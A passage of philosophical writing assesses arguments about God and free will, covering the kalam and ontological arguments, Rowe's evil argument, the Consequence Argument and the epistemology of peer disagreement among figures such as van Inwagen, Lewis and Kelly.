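Reichenbach's first condition is stricter than we need to decide whether a belief is rational. If there is no God, every argument for God is unsound and so, by his standard, bad. But a theist could still have excellent reasons to think that one of them is sound, just as physicists once had excellent reasons to believe in the ether. Richard Feldman's definition, which Hu quotes, fits the question better. On this definition, an argument is good for someone if she is justified in believing all its premises together and in believing that they support the conclusion, and if nothing she knows defeats it.

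Hu finds it strange to make an argument's quality depend on the person in this way. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, and it seems wrong to call his proof a bad argument for politicians because they can't follow it. That is fair if we are judging the proof, but an argument's quality is different from the support it gives to a particular person's belief. A politician who can't follow the proof can't use it to justify her own belief in the theorem. If she believes it, her reason is probably that mathematicians have checked the proof.

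An argument can therefore fail to convince other people and still give its holder good reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose Elizabeth's neighbour watched her buy a Saturn last week. He argues that she bought the car and has not sold it, so she owns it. A stranger who has heard that the neighbour often makes things up is reasonably unconvinced, but the neighbour is still reasonable in believing that Elizabeth owns the car.

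The neighbour saw something that the stranger did not, an advantage that a philosopher usually lacks. A theist and an atheist who argue about whether everything that begins to exist must have a cause generally have much the same evidence. The theist cannot justify her premise merely by saying that she has no obligation to convince anyone. She needs some reason to accept it, even if only that it seems true to her after careful thought, and she has to deal with the objections she knows about.

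Craig and Reichenbach accept that an argument can justify belief without winning over opponents. Hanna does too, since he thinks an argument can give some people knowledge while others continue to disagree. Van Inwagen seems to accept something close to this, since he remains confident of many controversial philosophical views though he thinks no argument for them would convince the ideal agnostics. Alexander thinks that someone who had only such arguments to rely on should be agnostic.

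Oppy says plainly that theists can be reasonable even if they have no successful arguments and cannot answer all their critics' questions. On Craig's reading of *Arguing about Gods*, the reasons that make a theist's belief rational may include the usual arguments for God. But in his later article, Oppy denies that a belief becomes more worthy of belief when you derive it from your other beliefs. A theist may then be reasonable, but not because of her arguments. Either way, he does not think that her failure to persuade him makes her irrational.

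### Arguments for atheism

All these standards apply to atheists too. If a theist needs a knockdown argument or one that would convert van Inwagen's agnostics, so does an atheist, and the argument from evil seems to be neither. Oppy, himself an atheist, holds that no argument against God passes his test. An atheist who dismisses the kalam argument because it does not persuade her must therefore let a theist dismiss the argument from evil for the same reason.

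Under a more lenient standard, more arguments could succeed on both sides. Fischer and Tognazzini's proposal would allow the argument from evil to succeed if it made a neutral listener somewhat less inclined to believe in God. By Feldman's definition, it could be a good argument for an atheist who has thought hard about the theist's replies and reasonably finds them implausible. Neither she nor the theist would have to convert the other.

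Lewis, who had warned against expecting knockdown arguments, apparently came to think that the argument from evil "succeeds conclusively". In a posthumous paper that Philip Kitcher completed from Lewis's notes, Lewis says that we can't escape the argument unless we set the standard for success unreasonably high. Ballantyne is unsure whether Lewis had changed his mind about knockdown arguments or only meant that nobody should require one.

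## What follows from rejecting a premise

A theist who disagrees with Lewis about the argument from evil has to find something wrong with it. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise is false, but she may not be able to say which one, or to show that any of them is false. How much she has to show depends on what the atheist claims the argument has achieved.

### Ways to resist a valid argument

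Suppose Elizabeth's neighbour argues that people own the cars they park in their drives every night, that Elizabeth parks a Saturn in hers every night, and that she therefore owns a Saturn. A doubter could resist this in several ways:

- **Deny a premise.** She says that people often keep rented cars in their drives.
- **Withhold judgement on a premise.** She says that she has no idea where Elizabeth parks.
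- **Undercut the reasons for a premise.** The neighbour says he sees the car from his window, and she points out that a hedge blocks his view.
- **Show that the argument assumes its conclusion.** She finds that he has only ever heard a car, and takes it to be a Saturn because he is already convinced that Elizabeth owns one.
- **Build a parallel argument with an absurd result.** A policewoman across the road parks a patrol car in her drive every night. By the same reasoning, she owns a patrol car.

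The rented cars and the patrol car show that one of the neighbour's premises is false, so his argument is unsound. The other replies show only that he has not proved his conclusion. None of the replies shows that Elizabeth does not own a Saturn, or that he is irrational to think she does. He may have watched her buy it.

A critic who shows that a premise in an argument for theism is unproved has shown that the argument is not a proof. To show that theists are irrational, she has to show that they have no adequate reason of any kind for their belief. Critics of theism sometimes overlook the difference between these two tasks.

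Lander University's *Petitio Principii* distinguishes two ways of assuming the conclusion. In a circular argument, a person's reason for believing a premise depends on the conclusion. In a question-begging argument, she asks her opponent to grant the point in dispute. But anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise, and could therefore accuse the other side of begging the question. The accusation is fair only if nobody would have a reason to accept the premise without first accepting the conclusion.

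### What a rejection costs

An atheist cannot consistently say that both premises of a valid argument for God are very likely true and that God almost certainly doesn't exist. If her credence in the conclusion is 0.1, her doubts about the two premises must add up to at least 0.9. She must then doubt at least one of them by 0.45 or more, so her credence in that premise can be at most 0.55.

The more premises an argument has, the less an opponent has to doubt each one. She could give every premise of a five-premise argument a credence of 0.82 and still give its conclusion only 0.1. An agnostic whose credence in God's existence is 0.5 could give each premise of a two-premise argument for it a credence of 0.75. So a short argument with plausible premises is harder for an opponent to reject than a long one, even if it doesn't persuade her. To reject it, she may have to take a view about causes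 or time that she had never considered.

### Moore's reversal

G. E. Moore was surer that he had two hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to cast doubt on it. He therefore kept that belief and inferred that one of the sceptic's premises was false. Anyone who is confident enough that a valid argument's conclusion is false can likewise reject one of its premises.

The American philosopher William Rowe, an atheist, showed how a theist could do this. In his best-known example, lightning starts a forest fire, and a badly burned fawn suffers for five days before it dies. He built an argument on such cases in 1979, and Rowe (2008), in *Peter Van Inwagen on the Problem of Evil*, returns to it. It is roughly this:

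1. There is intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
2. An all-knowing and wholly good being would have prevented any such suffering if it could.
3. So there is no being that is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.

A theist can accept the second premise, add that God exists, and conclude that there is no pointless suffering of this kind. Rowe named this the "G. E. Moore shift" and thought it was the theist's best reply. The theist does not have to say what good came of the fawn's five days of suffering, just as Moore did not have to say exactly where the sceptic had gone wrong. If her credence in God is 0.9 and her credence in the second premise is 0.95, her credence that the fawn's suffering was not pointless should be at least 0.85.

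The reply is only as good as the theist's other reasons for believing in God. An astrologer could reverse every argument against astrology by saying that he is surer of the planets' influence than of any statistics. Moore's example is convincing because he had excellent reason to believe that he had hands, as well as being sure of it. Theists who rely on the reversal need similar support, perhaps from other arguments or from experience.

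Compatibilists have used the same strategy. Hard determinists infer from determinism and incompatibilism that no one is free. William Lycan is surer that people sometimes act freely than of the philosophical principles behind incompatibilism, so he rejects incompatibilism. In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2010), he opposes some widely held opinions, including the opinion that compatibilists have to explain how free will and determinism can coexist. He thinks that two things are compatible if they could both be true, and that anyone who calls something impossible has to argue for it.

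But a libertarian is equally sure that people act freely and rejects determinism instead. The belief that we are free does not settle which of the hard determinist's premises to give up. *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism* (2022) shares Lycan's respect for common sense but argues that his defence of compatibilism fails and that the burden of proof may plausibly lie with compatibilists.

In another posthumous paper, Lewis offers what he calls a simple proof of compatibilism. He argues that we obviously have choices about what to do, and that nobody has settled whether determinism is true. So, for all we know, we have choices in a deterministic world, and therefore choice and determinism are compatible. The last step does not follow. Suppose a girl knows that there are 91 chairs in a hall but has not worked out whether 91 is prime. For all she knows, it is, but 91 is 7 times 13, so it could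 not have been prime.

Lewis still has a point against libertarians. If incompatibilism is true and we know that we are free, we can work out that determinism is false without any evidence from physics. Libertarians have to accept this strange way of learning about physics.

### A cause for the universe

William Lane Craig gives two reasons for the first premise of the kalam argument, that whatever begins to exist has a cause. One is that something cannot come from nothing. The other comes from experience. Bicycles and horses never appear out of nowhere, which would be odd if things could begin to exist without causes.

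Some critics deny the premise because, on many interpretations of quantum physics, nothing determines when an atom decays. Craig can reply that the decay still has causes, since it depends on the atom and its surroundings, and that a cause need not make its effect certain. A more serious criticism undercuts the appeal to experience. Every bicycle and horse began to exist in a universe that was already there. If time began with the universe, there was no moment before the universe existed, and we have no experience of anything beginning that way.

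Everything we have seen begin came from material that already existed, as a table comes from wood. So experience seems to support Craig's principle no better than it supports the principle that whatever begins to exist comes from existing material. If the universe includes all the matter there is, this second principle implies either that the universe had no beginning or that something material came before it. Most theists believe instead that God created it from nothing.

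A theist can answer that it seems obvious to her that nothing begins without any cause, but not that an all-powerful being would need materials. The distinction is reasonable, but in drawing it she relies on how the principles seem to her rather than on experience.

Craig defends the second premise, that the universe began to exist, partly by arguing that the past cannot be infinite. He uses the mathematician David Hilbert's example of a hotel with infinitely many rooms, all occupied. When a new guest arrives, the manager moves the guest in room 1 to room 2, the guest in room 2 to room 3, and so on, and gives the new guest room 1. Craig thinks this is absurd, and that an infinite series of past events would be absurd too. But the story contains no contradiction, and it may show only that infinite collections behave differently from finite ones.

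The philosopher Wes Morriston offers another parallel, in which God decrees that two angels will take turns praising him forever. There will then be infinitely many acts of praise, so if an infinite past is absurd, the endless future that Christians expect may be absurd too. Craig replies that at any moment the angels will have completed only a finite number of praises, whereas an infinite past would already be complete. Critics ask why that should matter, since there is one future praise for every natural number, just as there would be one past event.

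Craig also appeals to the Big Bang. Astronomers have strong evidence that the universe was once extremely hot and dense and has been expanding for almost 14 billion years. They disagree about whether this was the beginning of everything, because our best theory of gravity stops working at the very earliest times. So it is reasonable to withhold judgement on the second premise. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in that premise and 0.9 in the causal premise can have a credence as low as 0.4 that the universe has a cause.

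Atheists who reject the argument do not have to say that the universe came into existence for no reason. They might think that it had no beginning, or that it had an impersonal cause. They may have no proof of these possibilities either, and Craig can consistently find them less likely than his premises.

### If God is possible

A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. In *The Nature of Necessity* (1974), Plantinga calls a being "maximally excellent" in a possible world if it is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good there. He calls it "maximally great" if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. His argument is then very short:

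1. It is possible that there is a maximally great being.
2. So, in some possible world, there is a being that is maximally excellent in every possible world.
3. Our world is one of the possible worlds.
4. So there is a maximally excellent being in our world.

Plantinga's argument is valid in the logic that Gödel's argument also uses. But one can replace its first premise with "It is possible that there is no maximally great being." Then there is a possible world without one. A maximally great being would exist in every possible world, so there is no such being in any. This parallel argument is as short as Plantinga's, and its premise seems just as modest, since many people can conceive of a world that contains nothing but a pebble.

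Exactly one of the two arguments is sound, but an agnostic has no obvious way to tell which. Plantinga's premise is that God's existence is metaphysically possible, and she does not establish this by saying that there might be a God for all she knows. Someone who says that 91 might be prime has likewise not shown that it could be. Gödel tried to derive God's possibility from his axioms about positive properties, so the dispute becomes whether those axioms are true.

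The premise is logically equivalent to the conclusion, so an atheist who gives the conclusion a credence of 0.1 must give the premise 0.1 as well. She has to say that a maximally great being could not exist, not merely that none does. But she can still think that an all-powerful and perfectly good being exists in some possible worlds, because she denies only that any being could have these qualities in all of them.

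An ontological argument might seem bound to beg the question if its premise and conclusion are equivalent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Lewis wrote in 1970 that every ontological argument is either invalid or question-begging. Rowe similarly argues in *The Ontological Argument and Question-Begging* that, given Anselm's definition of God, anyone who grants that God is a possible thing has already granted that God exists.

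In *Does the Ontological Argument Beg the Question?* (Reasonable Faith), Craig answers that the equivalence shows only that the argument is valid. A person may think a maximally great being is possible before she has any opinion about whether one exists, and then realise what follows. Craig is right that she would not be reasoning in a circle. But once she sees what follows, she has to ask whether she still finds the premise obvious, and whether she finds it more obvious than the claim that there could be a world containing only a pebble.

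In *Maydole on Ontological Arguments*, Oppy says that no argument is sound if someone can successfully parody it. This fits the monk Gaunilo's objection that Anselm's reasoning would also prove the existence of a perfect island. Nobody believes in the island, so if the two arguments are alike, Anselm made a mistake somewhere. The parallel to Plantinga's argument concludes that there is no maximally great being, which is not absurd. So this parallel shows that Plantinga has not proved that God exists, but not that his argument is unsound.

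Plantinga claimed little more than this allows. He called his argument "victorious", a label Oppy repeats in *Reply to Richard Davis* while defending his view that no arguments of this type are good. But Plantinga also said that the argument perhaps does not prove its conclusion. He thought it showed that belief in God is rational, because it is rational to accept the premise. An atheist could make the same claim for the parallel argument. If so, the two arguments make it equally rational for theists and atheists to keep their beliefs.

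### Having no choice

The Consequence Argument depends on a rule about lack of choice, which van Inwagen calls Beta. Under this rule, if no one has any choice about whether p is true, and no one has any choice about whether q is true if p is, then no one has any choice about whether q is true. For example, no one has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether its explosion would end all life on earth. So if the sun does explode, no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

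The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument step by step, using H for a complete description of the world before there were any people, L for all the laws of nature, and P for any truth, such as that Elizabeth bought a Saturn.

1. If determinism is true, then H and L together entail P.
2. So it is a necessary truth that if H is true, then if L is true, P is true. No one has a choice about a necessary truth.
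3. No one has a choice about H. So, by Beta, no one has a choice about whether P is true if L is.
4. No one has a choice about L. So, by Beta again, no one has a choice about P.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first proved that if the rule were valid, a person who had no choice about either of two truths would have no choice about their both being true. They then imagined a coin that nobody tossed, though somebody could have. The coin did not land heads, and no one had a choice about that, because no one can make a tossed coin land heads. For the same reason, no one had a choice about its not landing tails. But someone did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it.

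Van Inwagen accepted that his rule was invalid and revised his definition of having no choice. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if she did it, the truth might have been false. If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads. So the truth that the coin did not land heads is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails.

He had been almost certain of the original rule but is much less confident of the new one. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, thinks the new rule deserves more confidence because it follows from standard principles about what would happen if things were different. If p would still be true whatever anyone did, and p guarantees q, then q would still be true whatever anyone did. So the dispute should move from the rule to the premises about the past and the laws of nature.

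The original rule may even be defensible. In *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), Pedro Merlussi points out that the coin is a counterexample only if there is no fact about how it would have landed. If it would have landed heads, then anyone who could have tossed it could have done something that would have made it land heads, so she arguably had a choice about whether it landed heads.

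Repairing the rule can make the premises harder to assess. As Hausmann admits, van Inwagen's revision uses a technical sense of being able to make something false. In that sense, a barber who shaves himself can "falsify" every falsehood, including the claim that 2 and 2 make 5. The claim is false and he does shave himself, so it is trivially true that the claim might be false if he shaved himself. This does not make the argument invalid. But van Inwagen's premises were persuasive because everyone agrees that we cannot change the past, whereas people may have no firm opinion about whether we can "touch" it in a technical sense.

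### Are we able to break the laws?

Lewis's reply to the Consequence Argument concerns those premises. Suppose determinism is true, and Lewis did not raise his hand to vote although he was able to. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. It seems to follow that he was able to change one of them, which is absurd.

Lewis thinks this confuses two abilities. One, which nobody has, is the ability to do something that would cause a law of nature to be false or would itself break a law. The other is the ability to do something that a person would do only if the laws had been slightly different. On his account, if he had raised his hand, a tiny departure from our laws would have occurred shortly before he decided to, so raising his hand would not have caused it. A compatibilist needs to believe only in the second ability.

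The philosopher Peter Graham, reviewing a collection of van Inwagen's essays in 2017, gives an example in Lewis's favour. A woman has a button in front of her and no desire at all to press it, so she doesn't. She says she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would first have wanted to. So she was able to press the button, and if she had, the recent past would have been different. Nothing in the story seems miraculous, and the example does not depend on whether determinism is true.

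Van Inwagen would deny that the woman could have pressed the button, because he thinks a person who sees every reason to do one thing and no reason to do another cannot do the other. He concludes that we are seldom free. A man who answers the telephone automatically, for example, could not have let it ring. Van Inwagen argues that anyone who accepts the principles behind incompatibilism should accept this too. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett agreed that it follows from them and thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism". Dennett reversed the argument, as Moore would have, because he is surer that people can ignore their telephones than that those principles are true.

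Van Inwagen also objects that Lewis gives ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) denies that free action in a deterministic world would require such an ability. But she thinks Lewis cannot rule out that we have it, given his view of the laws. She would fix this with a broadly conditional account of ability, on which what people can do depends on what would happen under certain conditions, such as if they tried to do it. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

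Lewis has shown that compatibilists need not believe in magical powers, but his distinction doesn't refute the common view that we can do only what the actual past and laws allow. *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that traditional compatibilists must deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and that both denials have theoretical drawbacks.

In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) gives a more recent version of the argument. He considers every world that might have been actual if someone had done something she was able to do. He assumes that these worlds all have the same laws as ours, and that each has at some time been in exactly the same state as ours. If determinism is true, only our own world meets both conditions, so nobody could have made anything turn out differently. The deduction is valid, but he says it does not demonstrate incompatibilism unless his two assumptions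 are self-evident or provable. He defends the assumption about the past with a remark by the philosopher Carl Ginet: "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." He doesn't expect to convince people who reject this assumption, and wants them only to understand why some incompatibilists find it self-evident.

Van Inwagen does not claim to offer a proof, so a compatibilist who rejects his assumptions has neither refuted such a claim nor shown that compatibilism is true. Graham thinks Lewis's reply is decisive, but says it undermines only the best argument for incompatibilism and leaves compatibilism no worse off than its rival. A libertarian can reasonably go on believing van Inwagen's assumptions if they still seem true to her after she considers Lewis's distinction.

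### Freedom to think

Some libertarians argue that determinists undermine their own reasoning. *An Explanation and Defense of the Free-Thinking Argument* gives this version:

1. If we lack libertarian freedom to think, we are never responsible for our beliefs.
2. We are sometimes responsible for our beliefs.
3. So we have libertarian freedom to think.

Being responsible for a belief, in this sense, means deserving praise or blame for how one reached it. Like James, defenders of the argument accept that we cannot simply decide what to believe. But they think we can choose whether to pay attention and consider objections, which makes us indirectly responsible for many of our beliefs.

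They support the first premise by imagining a mad scientist who controls all of a woman's thoughts. She would not deserve credit for her true beliefs or blame for her false ones, and they see no relevant difference if the laws of nature control her thoughts instead. They support the second premise by asking why anyone who rejects it should trust his own opinion if he is not responsible for rejecting it.

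Compatibilists can accept the second premise and deny the first. They think a person is responsible for a belief if she reached it by considering the evidence and would have responded to different evidence. A mathematician who follows a proof and cannot help believing the theorem is no less rational. The mad scientist case is different because he could give the woman any belief he liked, whatever her evidence. If he always made her believe exactly what her evidence supported, it would be less clear that she was irrational, though we might still hesitate to praise her.

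The special journal issue *Free Will and Epistemology* (2019) contains several criticisms of arguments in this family. In one paper, Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu ask whether such arguments depend on our being able to believe something or on our being able *not* to believe it. If a person ought to believe what her evidence supports, then perhaps she must be able to believe it. But a determinist can accept that she is able to believe it, since she does. The libertarian also needs the principle that she must be able not to believe it, which is much less obvious.

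Another argument for the same conclusion starts from the fact that everyone has some false beliefs about deep questions. If determinism is true, something other than ourselves made us hold these beliefs, and we cannot tell which they are. Defenders say this gives a determinist a reason to doubt all her beliefs about deep questions, including determinism. But a libertarian also has false beliefs and cannot tell which they are, so by the same reasoning she should doubt all her beliefs about deep questions, including libertarianism. She could answer that she was free to think more carefully, but she still would not know whether she did.

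Defenders of the argument also admit that undetermined thoughts are not enough. In a universe where everything happened at random, no one would be responsible for anything. So even if determinism threatened our rationality, libertarians would still have to explain how undetermined thoughts can be under our control.

The argument is not circular, because someone might accept its first premise after thinking about the mad scientist, before forming any view about free will. But the premise is very close to what compatibilists deny, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds. They can reject the premise without believing that reasoning is an illusion.

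### Evil and a possible story

Lewis begins *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993) by pointing out that, on Christian teaching, God could have prevented every evil deed or stopped it midway. He calls God "an accessory before, during, and after the fact". J. L. Mackie (1955) went further, arguing that theists contradict themselves by believing that God is all-powerful, that God is wholly good, and that there is evil. To derive a contradiction, Mackie added the premises that a good being always gets rid of as much evil as it is able to and that an all-powerful being can do anything at all.

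If Mackie was right that God and evil could not possibly exist together, then theism is false, however strong the evidence for it. But to answer him, Plantinga only had to find a possible situation in which both exist. Similarly, if someone claims that nobody who hates driving could own a car, it is enough to answer that Elizabeth could hate driving and have inherited her Saturn, even if this is unlikely or false.

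In Plantinga's story, God wants there to be people who freely do good. He can't make them freely do good, because if he made them do it, they would not be free. Mackie had asked why God did not create only people who would always freely choose what is right, since such people are possible. Plantinga replies that this is not entirely up to God. Suppose that if Elizabeth found a purse in the street, she would freely keep it. God could prevent her from keeping it, but he could not put her in that situation, leave her free, and have her hand it in.

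Plantinga says it is possible that everyone God could have created would freely do at least one wrong thing, whatever circumstances God put them in. If everyone suffered from this "transworld depravity", God could not have created a world with moral good and no moral evil, even by creating different people. Plantinga says it is also possible that free spirits such as fallen angels cause earthquakes and disease. Few people think this likely, but his argument only requires it to be possible.

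Plantinga's story assumes a libertarian view of freedom. If compatibilism were true, God could have chosen a past and laws that determined everyone always to do right, and they would still have been free. The story only has to be possible, so Plantinga does not have to show that we actually have libertarian free will. But he does need incompatibilism to be true, because if free will and determinism are compatible, they are compatible in every possible world.

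A theist who is not sure of incompatibilism could change the story to say that God might value undetermined choices for their own sake, even if people could be free without them. The story would then depend on whether such choices could be valuable enough to justify the evil that comes with them.

Rowe thought nobody had proved a contradiction in theism and that, if incompatibilism is true, there is a fairly strong case that there isn't one. Plantinga's reply doesn't defeat Rowe's own argument about the fawn, because Rowe claims only that its suffering makes God unlikely. As he says, many false claims are logically possible, so showing that God and the fawn's suffering could both exist does little to weaken the evidence against God.

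Theists who answer Rowe therefore need a better explanation of why God would allow such suffering, or a reason to doubt his first premise, that some suffering is pointless. Some say that, for all we know, God could not have spared the fawn in Rowe's example without losing a greater good. This undercuts Rowe's reasons for the premise without showing that it is false. But people who are so unsure which suffering is pointless may also wonder whether they ought to prevent suffering themselves.

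Van Inwagen's stories are more ambitious than Plantinga's, since he wants agnostics to think his might well be true. Even so, as Fischer and Tognazzini explain, he is offering a "defence" and not a "theodicy", an account of why God actually allows evil. In his story about animals, any world that God could have made with complex conscious creatures would either contain about as much suffering as ours or be "massively irregular", with God constantly interfering in nature. Such irregularity would be at least as bad as the suffering.

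Rowe replies that God could have let the fawn die on the first day instead of the fifth, and that one act of mercy would hardly make the world massively irregular. Van Inwagen offers an answer in his discussion of a man who cut off a young woman's arms. God may have had to allow some horrors, and there may be no exact number that would have served his purpose. In the same way, a government that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour could have chosen 29, but it had to draw the line somewhere. This explains why God might allow one more horror than he needed to, but not why he would draw the line where he did rather than far lower.

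Mackie claimed that the existence of God and the existence of evil contradict each other, so the mere possibility that fallen angels cause the suffering in nature is an adequate reply to him. But if the mere possibility that the universe began without a cause is enough to defeat Craig's argument, the possibility of fallen angels is enough to defeat Rowe's. An atheist who wants the fawn's suffering to count as evidence against God has to accept that premises can support a conclusion without proving it, including when theists offer them.

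## Whether disagreement among informed people makes belief unreasonable

Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis disagreed for many years about whether free will is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen thought that Lewis perfectly understood every argument he could give for incompatibilism, and considered him a formidably able philosopher. Yet he still believed that Lewis was wrong. In a 1996 essay on Clifford's principle, van Inwagen asked how he could be justified in this belief, and admitted that he did not know.

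There seem to be four possibilities, all of them uncomfortable for him:

1. One of them lacked sufficient evidence. But they had the same arguments to go on, so if these were not enough for Lewis, they were not enough for van Inwagen either. Both men should then have suspended judgement, and so should almost everyone else with a firm opinion in philosophy.
2. One of them had enough evidence but was at fault in how he used it. Van Inwagen could not believe this of Lewis, and he did not believe it of himself.
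3. Both were rational. In that case the same arguments allow opposite conclusions, and it is hard to see why van Inwagen should think that his own conclusion is the true one.
4. One of them had an insight that he could not put into words. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had such an insight about free will and that Lewis did not. It would have to be "incommunicable", because he had done all he could to communicate it.

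Lewis could have made the same guess about himself, and a mistake can feel exactly like an insight to the person who makes it.

### What counts as evidence?

Van Inwagen used this case against people who say that religious believers violate Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence. He argued that if evidence includes only what one person can show another, such as arguments, documents and photographs, then he and Lewis had the same evidence, and it was not enough to settle the question. By that standard, most people's political beliefs would also fail Clifford's test, because equally well-informed people reject them.

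Alternatively, evidence might include insights that a person cannot put into words. Van Inwagen may then have had sufficient evidence for incompatibilism. But a theist may also have sufficient evidence for God, and a critic who has heard and rejected all her arguments is in no position to say that she doesn't.

A critic could accept the narrow meaning of "evidence" and conclude that we should give up our disputed political and philosophical beliefs along with religious ones. This is consistent, but the critic would have to give up atheism as well. She would probably have to give up Clifford's principle too, since many philosophers have read his essay carefully and still reject the principle.

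### Moving towards one's equals

Some philosophers think we should give up most of our disputed beliefs, or at least hold them with much less confidence. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in her head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have often done this before and have been right about equally often. Christensen thinks that both should become much less confident and take the two answers about equally seriously. The first friend cannot reasonably argue that the answer is $43 and so the other must have made a mistake, because the disagreement calls her own arithmetic into question.

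Richard Feldman applied the same idea to religion in 2007. Unlike his students, he thought that theists and atheists could not both be reasonable once they had discussed all their reasons with one another. In his view, a body of evidence supports at most one attitude to a claim, so two people who share all their evidence and know that they disagree should both suspend judgement.

Feldman also answers van Inwagen's appeal to insight. Van Inwagen knew that compatibilism seemed as clearly true to Lewis as incompatibilism did to him, which was evidence that Lewis might have an insight. Unless van Inwagen had some reason to trust his own impression more, the two impressions should have cancelled out.

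Moving towards the views of one's equals does not always lead to suspending judgement. The woman in the earlier example ended up with a credence of 0.22 that God exists. Her brother started at only 0.001, and if he agrees with her about all the evidence, including animal suffering, he will end up at about 0.0025. If they both then move to the midpoint, they will share a credence of about 0.11, and both will still think that God probably doesn't exist.

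The restaurant example is persuasive because the friends can check their past answers. Nobody has a record of being right about God or free will, so it is much harder to tell whether two people are equally likely to be right. Adam Elga makes a related point with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those other questions too. So even if Ann ignores their dispute about abortion, she has no reason to think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it.

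A theist could say the same of an atheist who disagrees with her about miracles and the soul. But then the more widely two people disagree, the less each has to worry about their disagreement, which seems too convenient. Van Inwagen and Lewis disagreed about much besides free will. Lewis thought, for example, that other possible worlds are as real as ours, but van Inwagen did not conclude from this that Lewis was a poor judge of philosophical questions.

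### Standing by the evidence

Thomas Kelly objects that the midpoint can be the wrong place to end up. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person assesses it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while her equally able colleague makes a mistake and arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, she has abandoned the right answer because of her colleague's mistake. In 2005 Kelly argued that she could keep her original view. He later allowed that a colleague's disagreement is some evidence against her view, so she may have to move a little, but not always half-way.

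The colleague will also think that she assessed the evidence correctly, so neither of them can use Kelly's view to find out who made the mistake. That does not make the view false, since a student who accepts a fallacious proof is less justified than one who accepts a good proof, even if both feel equally sure. But if Kelly is right, either van Inwagen or Lewis responded less well to the arguments, and van Inwagen was reluctant to say that Lewis had.

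Sometimes a disagreement itself gives us reason to distrust the other person. If the friend in the restaurant says that her share of a bill under $100 is $450, we can reasonably conclude that she is mistaken or joking. Some atheists think belief in God is about that absurd, and some theists think the same of atheism. But a person who has heard the best arguments on the other side and still finds its conclusion that absurd should at least wonder why so many competent people do not.

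### Does the rule defeat itself?

Kelly is as well informed about disagreement as Christensen is, and he rejects Christensen's view. Suppose Christensen starts with a credence of 0.9 that we should move halfway towards the views of our equals, and Kelly has a credence of 0.1. If Christensen follows his own rule, his credence will drop to 0.5. He will then no longer believe the rule, and will have lost his reason for following it.

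The demand for proof, as we saw, has a similar problem. Christensen's rule could still be true even if nobody should be confident of it. Christensen accepts this, and he thinks that any view that requires modesty about our opinions will sometimes require modesty about itself.

Elga tries to avoid the problem by making the rule an exception to itself. If a consumer magazine recommends one toaster but also tells readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends a different one, readers cannot follow all its advice. A magazine that gives advice about both toasters and magazines therefore has to recommend itself. Elga thinks that any basic rule for forming beliefs must likewise exempt itself from any doubt it calls for, so the exception is not special treatment for this rule.

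His reply may save the rule from inconsistency, but it gives no one who doubts the rule a reason to accept it. Someone who tells theists that they must suspend judgement because informed people disagree with them is relying on a principle that informed people also reject. She can believe it if she finds the arguments for it convincing, but then it is hard to see why theists and libertarians cannot do the same with their own views.

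### More than one rational answer

Permissivists think that van Inwagen and Lewis could both have been rational. In *Permissivism about Religious Belief*, Jackson defends this view about God, arguing that many common bodies of evidence allow more than one attitude to theism. Some people's evidence allows them either to believe or to suspend judgement, while other people's also allows disbelief. She makes exceptions for people such as a mystic with an overwhelming experience of God. She also quotes Paul Draper, who ends a book by saying that he is, and ought to be, an atheist.

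One of her reasons is that able people have long disagreed. In a poll that ranked the most important Western philosophers, she counts eight of the top ten as theists of some kind, whereas most philosophers today are atheists. This supports her view less than it might seem to, because the evidence has changed since Aquinas, for example, who wrote before Darwin. The disagreement among today's theists and atheists is better support, because they have read much the same books and many of them seem sensible.

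Jackson also points to the strength and variety of the evidence on both sides, which includes philosophical arguments, scientific findings, testimony and personal experience. Almost every argument has met with objections, replies and further objections. She says that the evidence for theism and the evidence for atheism are "on a par, not tied". When the evidence is exactly tied, as it is with a fair coin, we have to suspend judgement about how the coin will land. A small addition breaks a tie: if two bags of flour weigh the same, one extra spoonful makes one of them heavier. But if we cannot say whether a certain violinist is a greater artist than a certain sculptor, learning that the violinist was slightly better than we had thought would not settle the matter. Similarly, one more small piece of evidence for God would probably not oblige every undecided person to become a theist.

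Her third reason comes from the problem of divine hiddenness. J. L. Schellenberg argues that a loving God would not let anyone who was open to believing in him fail to believe through no fault of their own, and that such people exist. Some theists reply that every unbeliever is resisting the evidence. Jackson finds that implausible, since some unbelievers wish they could believe. She seems to be right, but this shows only that it can be rational not to believe in God, not that belief would be rational on the same evidence. An atheist could say that the evidence is ambiguous, so everybody should suspend judgement.

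### Coins and pills

Roger White objects that a permissivist might as well toss a coin to decide what to believe. He also compares permissive cases to taking a pill that randomly produces either a belief or its opposite. Someone who discovered that she believed in God only because of such a pill should stop trusting her belief. White thinks that the religion of a person's parents is accidental in much the same way.

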